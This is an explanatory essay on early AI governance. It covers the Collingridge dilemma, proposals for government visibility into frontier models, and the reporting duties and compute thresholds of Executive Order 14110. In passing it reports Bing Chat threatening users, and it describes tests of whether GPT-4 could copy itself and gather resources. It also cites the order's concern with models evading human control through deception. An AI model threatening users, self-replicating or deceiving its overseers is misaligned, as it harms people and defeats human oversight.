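# Reporting duties and early government access to AI models: the 2023 strategy of gathering information before setting limits

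## The Collingridge dilemma and what governments could not see in 2023

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects and hardest to control once they know them. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Britain, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In 2023 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom faced this dilemma with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Officials knew little about what these models could do, and both governments decided to find out more before restricting anything.

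### The dilemma and Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harm only if they know the harm is coming and can still change the technology. He thought these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify stepping in. Later, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could still easily change the design and use of cars, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time the damage was plain, the car had become very hard to change.

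Governments face an information problem early on because a technology's effects become visible only as people build it into products, use it widely and arrange other things around it. A new technology is also still changing, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, so little about it is settled enough to study.

The later difficulty, the power problem, comes from entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. They also note that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and AI in early 2023 is hard to place. Developers were still changing their methods. Yet Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*,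 had already charted a burst of very large language models about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, from developers in the United States, China, Israel and South Korea, among others. Governments may therefore have already missed part of the early period.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to solve the information problem with better forecasts. Collingridge thought this hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can find errors in their beliefs but can never finally justify them. In Collingridge's view, people make decisions about a new technology under ignorance, meaning they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He therefore turned to the power problem. If mistakes are bound to happen, he argued, a society should prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to undo, which he called corrigible. A decision is highly corrigible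 when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can repair at little expense.

Genus and Stirling argued in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that monitoring for errors is only part of what Collingridge proposed, though readers often reduce his proposal to it. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they would not depend on any one, and to favour options with low fixed costs where nobody could predict the cost of a remedy. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and a need for specialised infrastructure, traits he found in nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Frontier AI plainly also requires heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

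The flexibility Collingridge recommends costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or whether it would be worth the expense. Croy concludes that Collingridge's advice fails because it requires the foresight Collingridge had declared impossible, and that prediction in practice comes in degrees. Liebert and Schmidt worry instead that anyone who applied the criteria strictly might end up developing no new technology at all.

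A government that tries to improve its visibility is therefore working on the half of the dilemma that Collingridge considered harder to solve. Visibility here means the government's ability to know which models companies are building, what the models can do and how well the companies protect them. Croy's objection partly supports this policy, since officials need some knowledge before they can judge how much control is justified. Examining an existing model is also easier than forecasting what AI will do to society. Examination may well help officials discover a mistake quickly, which is part of what Collingridge meant by corrigible, but it doesn't make the mistake easy to undo. That requires either a technology that is easy to change or a binding limit, which is a legal rule that can stop, delay or set conditions on the training or release of a model.

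### What training compute measures, and what it leaves open

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Training sets those numbers, which start out more or less random. The computer uses them to predict the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document for the model that the company released in March 2023, describes a further stage, fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model to give answers that human raters prefer. Work of this kind after the main training run is called post-training.

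Training compute, a measure of what goes into a model, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins from the number of chips and how long they will run.

Compute does predict one property of the result very well, the loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts text on average. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the formula that the company used:

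L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. Engineers fit the constants a, b and c to results from small models. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

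Loss is only an indirect measure of what an official wants to know, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. OpenAI also tried to forecast something more concrete, how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in a test set called HumanEval. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. Most of them came close, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI limited the method to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts, because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The abilities that worry a security official may well be ones that small models do not show at all.

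Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, had collected examples of such abilities a year earlier. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion. The researchers compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. A model's average performance is likewise easier to predict than its performance on a particular task.

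Some of this abruptness comes from how researchers score abilities. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cites research in which certain abilities appear more gradually under finer measures. If a test of addition gives credit only when every digit is right, a model can improve steadily but score zero for a long time before it suddenly succeeds. Partial credit would reveal the steady progress. But finer measures help forecasters only if they already know which ability to measure.

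Later research has reduced the difficulty but not removed it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews work finding that, under controlled conditions, scores on specific tasks often follow simple laws in training compute. It also notes that models with similar compute can perform very differently, because post-training draws out abilities to different degrees. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, even with the training and validation data held the same, performance on a given task more often than not followed no predictable law, though it allows that better techniques might change this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of performance on specific tasks as an open challenge.

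A company that knows a larger model will be better on average can justify the expense without knowing what specific things the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues thought this drove the rapid development of large models. Building models this way also made the information problem worse than it would be for a technology whose makers understood it before they sold it. In 2023, developers knew some facts about a new model that the government didn't, such as its size, but there were other facts that nobody knew.

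### What a government could know in early 2023

Finding out what a finished model can do requires testing it, and a systematic test is usually called an evaluation. Testers may give the model a fixed set of questions and score the answers, or they may try to make it fail or do harm, which is called red-teaming. Either way, they learn only about what they thought to try. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, so a product that seemed to have one purpose had the whole range of GPT-3's abilities. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore better evidence than a test that finds none.

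In early 2023 nearly all testing of frontier models took place inside the companies or at their invitation. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it, and in the meantime brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. These efforts were serious, but OpenAI chose the testers. It acknowledged that they tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its approach probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

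Governments mostly had to rely on what companies published, and companies were publishing less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included the model's score on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, but omitted its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. Officials also could not easily have studied a comparable model of their own. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that in 2022 the largest language models anyone could freely download were 10 to 100 times smaller than those in industry.

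No American or British rule then in use entitled officials to see a company's training plans or the results of its internal tests. The UK government conceded in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that developers had no clear channels for sharing information with government, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the companies' own evaluations. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which the British government had set up that spring, warned in its first progress report of companies "marking their own homework". In Genus and Stirling's account, Collingridge thought that the backers of a technology escape criticism most easily where scrutiny is weak or where those scrutinising it cannot form an independent view.

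A government needs staff with technical expertise to form an independent view of AI models. When Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, arrived in June 2023, his department of roughly 1,500 civil servants had one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience in the field. Even with full access to a model, the department could have done little with it. Within 11 weeks the Taskforce's team had more than 50 years of collective experience, and by its second progress report it had 150 years. In that report, the Taskforce described itself as building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. If that was accurate, the American government had no such team either. By the spring of 2024, the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, had hired more than 30 technical researchers.

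In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading AI companies had voluntarily promised the Taskforce priority access to their models. In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent state body responsible for testing models. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which legally required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information, though they did not need its approval. In both countries, companies still decided whether to release their models.

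## The argument for gathering information before setting limits

The American order and the British promise of access both fitted reasoning that AI policy researchers had been developing since 2021. They argued that a government that knows little about AI will probably write bad rules for it. Learning more is much less burdensome than limiting the technology, so they thought officials should understand AI before deciding on limits.

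### How the proposal developed

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, wrote that AI had repeatedly caught governments off guard. They cited Collingridge on technologies that move faster than the institutions meant to govern them. They wanted governments to keep measuring what AI systems can do and what effects they have, much as governments track inflation.

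Whittlestone and Clark took facial recognition as an example. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn such occasional audits into continuous testing. They wanted government staff to do the core of the work, partly to make the state less dependent on outsiders.

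This was a modest plan by the standards of 2023. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said that officials should have no more access to company information than an ordinary customer. Developers still published enough at the time that officials could estimate the training compute of many systems from research papers. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, the gap in knowledge between companies and governments would widen, new products would take officials by surprise, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow.

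Governments could no longer rely on published papers for information about new models once OpenAI had withheld the size and training compute of GPT-4. In the week that Britain announced its pledges of early access, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, published *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. In it, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that companies should also send the government a "training run report" on each of their most powerful new models. Each report would include the amount of compute, the type, number and location of the chips, and the results of the company's own tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. Companies would report voluntarily, ideally at least a month before training began and again at least a month before release. A policy manager and two technical experts could run a pilot of the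 scheme.

Mulani and Whittlestone did not think early access could replace these reports. Companies could run some tests that government staff lacked the expertise to run. Officials can't learn some facts about a model, such as how much compute went into it, by using it. And companies can send officials a report before there is a finished model to examine.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) called the idea "regulatory visibility". Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that regulators without good information would aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfired. It argued that frontier models made this especially likely because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly and models could spread before anyone reacted. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users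 posted the model's parameters on public websites within a week.

They described three main ways for regulators to learn what AI companies were doing. Companies could disclose information voluntarily, the law could require them to report it, or regulators could audit them, either directly or through third parties. Legal protection for whistleblowers would supplement all three. Audits give the most assurance, because voluntary disclosures and required reports both rely on the company's own account. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and in 2023 safety standards for frontier models barely existed. Required reports were therefore about the most a government could impose right away.

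*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only governments should see the commercially sensitive details of how a company trains and deploys its models. Information about risks, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that reported too. Companies would include near misses, which existing public databases of AI incidents left out. To use the reports, a government body would need good security, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially.

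These proposals came from a fairly small group of people. Whittlestone helped write three of them, four people worked on both *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Responsible Reporting*, and several contributors worked for companies that would have had to do the reporting. This may help explain why companies found the idea easy to accept, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that he wanted the government to have "much more insight" into companies like his.

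### What others wanted in 2023

Some people wanted licensing, under which a developer needs the government's permission to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one. Governments already license drugs and experimental aircraft this way. Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, called for licensing. In a January 2022 poll, 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey put support at 70%.

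Anderljung and colleagues thought governments should require licences only for the riskiest activities, and only when there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Acting too early could lock in bad rules and burden research, including safety research. But they thought governments could start gathering more information about AI development straight away. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, later proposed a middle course. The law would immediately require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, and regulators would closely monitor how they did so. Detailed rules would come later. They reasoned that an official with limited expertise can more easily judge whether a company's precautions are adequate than write good ones.

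In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling instead for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains in detail why waiting to set limits might be dangerous. A government that delays may lose the ability to impose them. AI chips may spread to too many places to track. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, by estimates that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a developer may eventually be able to train a dangerous model on a small, hidden cluster. Once someone has trained such a model, nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

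Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Yet *The Closing Window* also recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. Barnett therefore agrees with the advocates of visibility about reporting, but does not think it is enough for now. Barnett also wants governments to track chips and keep their manufacture concentrated, so that a limit remains possible.

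A third group wanted no new rules, at least against catastrophic risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which defends a duty to regulate, reports the opposing argument that regulators should wait until they know more, because the danger is neither imminent nor likely and regulation would hold back a very beneficial technology. The advocates of visibility agreed that governments knew too little, but they did not expect governments to learn more just by waiting, since companies had good commercial reasons to keep the information private.

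### What the information is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to gather information before setting limits. Suppose officials believe there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody limits it, it will cause 100 units of harm. If officials limit it, society will lose benefits worth 30 units, whether or not the models are dangerous.

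Without more information, a limit brings a guaranteed loss of 30, while doing nothing brings an average loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so doing nothing is the better choice. Now suppose a free and perfect test tells officials whether the models are dangerous before they decide. They impose the limit only when it is needed, and the average loss drops to 0.2 × 30 = 6.

Real information arrives more slowly than this and is of lower quality. Each row of the table from the third onward adds one difficulty to those in the rows above it.

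| Situation | Expected cost | Saving from information |
|---|---|---|
| No information, so no limit | 20 | 0 |
| Free and perfect information | 6 | 14 |
| By the time it arrives, a limit costs 60 | 12 | 8 |
| Tests catch only half of dangers | 16 | 4 |
| The state can act on only half of its findings | 18 | 2 |

A short formula gives the last column:

saving = p × d × a × (H − L)

Here p is the probability of danger, d is the share of dangers that the tests catch, a is the share of findings on which the state can act, H is the harm, and L is the cost of a limit by the time the state imposes it. In the last row, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 2. Because the terms multiply, even excellent tests are worth nothing if the state cannot act on the findings or if a limit has become as costly as the harm.

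The example assumes that a limit removes all the harm, that no harm happens while officials wait, and that tests never raise a false alarm. The assumption about false alarms matters most. In the fourth row, a limit costs 60 and the tests catch half of dangers. If the tests also wrongly flagged one safe generation in ten, a flagged generation would be dangerous with a probability of about 0.56. Leaving it alone would then cause about 56 in harm on average, which is less than the limit costs, so sensible officials would ignore the warning and the tests would save nothing. Harm during the wait weakens the argument less. If a tenth of the harm struck before the results came in, the 12 in the third row would rise to 14.

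People who disagreed in 2023 can be seen as putting different numbers into this calculation. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 0.4 would expect to lose 40 by doing nothing and 30 by imposing a limit at once. If they waited for tests that catch half of dangers, and the loss from a limit rose to 60 in the meantime, they would expect to lose 32. This person should impose the limit now, unless the tests are better than that. Someone who thinks a limit would give up enormous benefits would replace the 30 with a much larger number and wait.

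How much harm delay does is also open to dispute. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where a risk spreads exponentially, the losses from postponing action often multiply, while the losses from acting early often only add up. If so, a rise from 30 to 60 is too optimistic. In Barnett's worst cases, a limit becomes impossible, so later information would have no value.

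The example leaves out that governments can set limits and learn at the same time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reviews economic models, including one by Koh and Sanguanmoo in which a speed limit on the technology adapts as society learns about its dangers. They found that this kind of limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. A mild early limit might therefore be worth having even for a government that mainly wants to learn, because it gives more time for the tests.

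### The case against

Many critics of the information-first approach fear that it becomes an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for more evidence about AI with what defenders of tobacco said in the 1960s and opponents of climate policy around 1990. In each case, people asked for certainty that nobody could supply in time. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at severe future harms from advanced models, he said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

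Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence tends to understate the risks. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in early 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

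Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient limits what companies can sell, while a nutrition label only makes them disclose what their products contain. Not knowing an ingredient's risks can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of the second kind for AI, from registering models to reporting incidents. By their count, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one of these, a government AI institute, by February 2025.

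This is a good defence of reporting duties, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about delay. A government can require reports for years and still find the evidence insufficient if it never says what would be sufficient. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma", and says it is still uncertain how useful the new transparency and incident-reporting rules are in practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) partly addresses the problem by counting simulations, modelling and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm, so officials need not wait for an accident. Officials could also state in advance which test results would lead them to act.

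State bodies may also come to depend on the companies they watch. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that the British and American institutes got access to unreleased models through close relationships with leading companies. Officials may then go easy on a company, especially if their oversight rests on promises the industry devised. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that under voluntary commitments, governments learn only what companies choose to disclose. Larger disclosures may not help either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

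Advocates of visibility reply that government ignorance makes capture worse. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to hire experts, consult a wide range of groups, rotate staff and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. Kolt and colleagues would have independent specialists advise the government on what companies should report. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that hasty lawmaking also exposes the public to capture, particularly where an industry knows far more than its regulators, so skipping the information stage would not remove the problem. A licensing agency that understood little about AI would presumably have to rely on the companies even more. Still, expertise cannot make up for the lack of a legal right to information. If a company can withdraw access whenever it likes, even a skilled institute has a reason not to upset it.

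Companies have the opposite fear, that reports will lead to controls, and they have some grounds for it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this could happen and supports it. A duty to notify the government of a large training run could become a duty to assess its risks, and then a requirement to get approval. A duty to share safety test results could become a government power to block a release. Belfield expects the early requirements to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards.

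Casper and colleagues accept that this might happen, but argue that any later limit would result from the information persuading policymakers, and that it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses. I think companies weigh the matter differently, because a company deciding whether to run a test must consider how the result might harm it. Casper and colleagues themselves quote legal advice that warns engineers against putting hazards in writing, in case the documents turn up in court. Kolt and colleagues recognised that a reporting scheme might discourage companies from looking for dangers, as did Mulani and Whittlestone.

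The proposed remedies conflict to some extent. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from their reports and penalizing those that misreport. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, to deter carelessness. Legal protection makes companies more candid but weakens that deterrent. A law could ease the conflict by requiring companies to run certain tests. If it only requires them to hand over the results of tests they chose to run, a company can test less and still comply.

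### Five questions to ask of any such measure

The following questions help compare measures that aim at visibility. Coverage, depth and checking affect d in the formula above, which is how many dangers the government catches. Timing affects L, the cost of a limit, and legal power affects a, the share of findings the state can act on.

1. Whom does the measure cover? A threshold of training compute picks out a few large developers, but as methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models. Casper and colleagues argue that a threshold can be crude when the only duty is to report, because a company caught by mistake merely does some extra paperwork.

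2. How deep does it see? Officials might learn only that a large training run is taking place, or they might receive test results, use the model themselves, or inspect the company's security. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a study of rules on disclosing training data, concludes that disclosures must contain enough detail for someone to act on them.

3. How early does the information arrive? Notice before training leaves the most options open. By the time a company offers a finished model for testing, its staff may already be using it, and thieves could already have stolen it.

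4. Can the government check what companies tell it? Companies may misreport by accident or on purpose. Officials can catch this only if they can audit the company, run their own tests or hear from employees.

5. What power follows from a finding? Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no real connection to the people who make decisions. Even a well-connected body may find a serious danger and have no legal means of delaying the model's release.

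## The American reporting duty: who had to report what

President Biden set out the American reporting duty in section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose it under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 national defence law that lets the president demand information from companies. Developers had to report on the largest models, and owners on the largest computing clusters. In the same section, Biden also asked for rules under a different law that would require cloud companies to report on foreign customers.

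### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

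Such a company had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about any training it was doing or planning and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how it guarded them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so officials need to know where the copies are to know who can use it.

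The company also had to hand over results from red-teaming. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on such tests, and companies would then report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until the guidance existed, they had to report any red-teaming they had done on these subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
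- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"
- whether it could copy or spread itself

The phrase about influence is vague enough to cover both a model that spreads propaganda and one that operates machinery. Companies also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved a model's results on these tests.

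During this interim period, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so the order did not remove the incentive to test less that Mulani and Whittlestone had warned about.

Biden applied the duty to report clusters more broadly than the duty to report models. It covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations" that acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster, while the duty on models mentioned only companies. Under a literal reading, a university would have had to report its cluster but not the model it trained there. Owners had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. These reports didn't describe any particular model, but officials could use them to check the reports on models. If a company owned an enormous cluster and reported no large training run, officials could ask what it was using the cluster for.

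Section 4.2 let the Commerce Secretary demand information from developers, but not block a training run, impose a waiting period or attach conditions to a release. It also set no standard that a model had to pass. If a company's tests showed that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company had to send the results to the government, but section 4.2 did not prevent it from releasing the model the same day. To act on such a report, officials would have had to persuade the company or use another law. The section also did not provide for government staff to test models themselves, so they would have depended heavily on the company's own account.

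### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Developers can rent a cluster from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft instead of owning one. Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report when a foreign person or company used their machines to train a large model that might help with malicious hacking. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

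This plan rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives the president power over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. In a letter to Congress, printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden tied the plan to the emergency declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. This probably explains why the plan covered only foreign customers and only models useful for hacking, while the duty on developers also covered biological weapons and loss of human control.

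The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the reporting duty, published the proposed cloud rule on 29 January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) and invited comments until 29 April. The rule combined the new reports with a plan, from an order of January 2021, to make cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were. A cloud company would have 15 days to report a transaction, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, the law firm Kelley Drye repeats the department's example of a foreign corporation that signs an agreement to train a large model on an American company's machines. If the model met the technical conditions, the cloud company would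 have to report the deal, so officials might hear of the training run before it began.

Biden also wanted to cover foreign resellers, firms that rent American computing power and then rent it out to others. They would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. An American cloud company would have to cut off any reseller that did not report large training runs. This was the only outright prohibition in section 4.2, and it applied to resellers that failed to report, regardless of what the model could do.

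Cloud companies' reports would have been less detailed than developers' reports. A cloud company knows who is renting its chips and for how long, but it has no red-teaming results for a customer's model. It also sees only the part of a training run done on its own chips, so a customer who split a run among several cloud companies might not look like a large developer to any of them.

### The thresholds in numbers

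Officials wanted reports on training that had not yet happened, so they could not wait for tests to show which models were dangerous. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined them, the thresholds in the order applied.

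| What had to be reported | Threshold | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | A trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | 10 billion parameters and about 1.7 trillion tokens |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision |

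The drafting was loose in places. For example, the interim threshold covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read strictly, that includes only models that already exist, but the rest of the section clearly requires reports on planned training too.

Developers can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which developers split the training text. The six comes from the way training works. To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters therefore crosses the threshold at

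10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

which is about 17 trillion.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models of this kind, counts only the active parameters in the formula. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, uses about 30 billion for each token. A comment on the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* puts the model's training data at about 15 trillion tokens and its training compute at about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

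A developer can also work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips actually achieve. The developers of Thomson used utilisation figures measured while training a smaller model. Their estimate was about 2.2 times higher than if they had assumed 30%. Section 4.2 did not prescribe a counting method, so a company close to the threshold had some room to choose one.

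A cluster at Biden's reporting threshold could train a reportable model in about a month. At full theoretical speed, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second reaches the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real clusters are slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) assumed utilisation of 30% to 50% in its cost estimates. At 40%, the same run takes about 29 days.

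Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the chip is twice as fast and 50,000 are enough. Because the order did not specify a precision, the number of H100s that made a cluster reportable depended on which precision its owner used to calculate the cluster's speed.

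Few organisations could have had such a cluster when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2023 was equivalent to 103,000 H100s. The order counted only machines in a single data centre joined by very fast connections, so even OpenAI would barely have qualified, and only if all its chips had been in one place. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four days.

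Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Such a model might be dangerous even if it is small compared with a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10^23 operations, the lower threshold, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at the cloud prices of December 2023, so a well-funded university laboratory could afford a reportable biological model. At the same rate, 10^26 operations would have cost hundreds of millions. A developer who added a large amount of biological data to an ordinary language model would have faced the general threshold, because the lower one applied only when the training data was mainly biological.

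### Compute as a trigger for reporting

The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under a definition based on dangerous abilities, like the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model, a developer can't be sure a model qualifies until it has been trained and tested, which is too late to give the government early notice. Compute is also fairly hard to dispute, and a high threshold spares small companies and most researchers. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) calls compute a workable proxy for the frontier but argues that legal definitions should change over time and depend on what models can do.

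It is a poor measure of danger, however, and became a worse one soon after Biden signed the order. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on the main training run as on post-training. Then they found ways to get far more out of post-training, especially by teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let developers cut the main run roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of main training and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of main training, with post-training still at $2 million. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

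More compute has also produced disappointing results. The AI news publication Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

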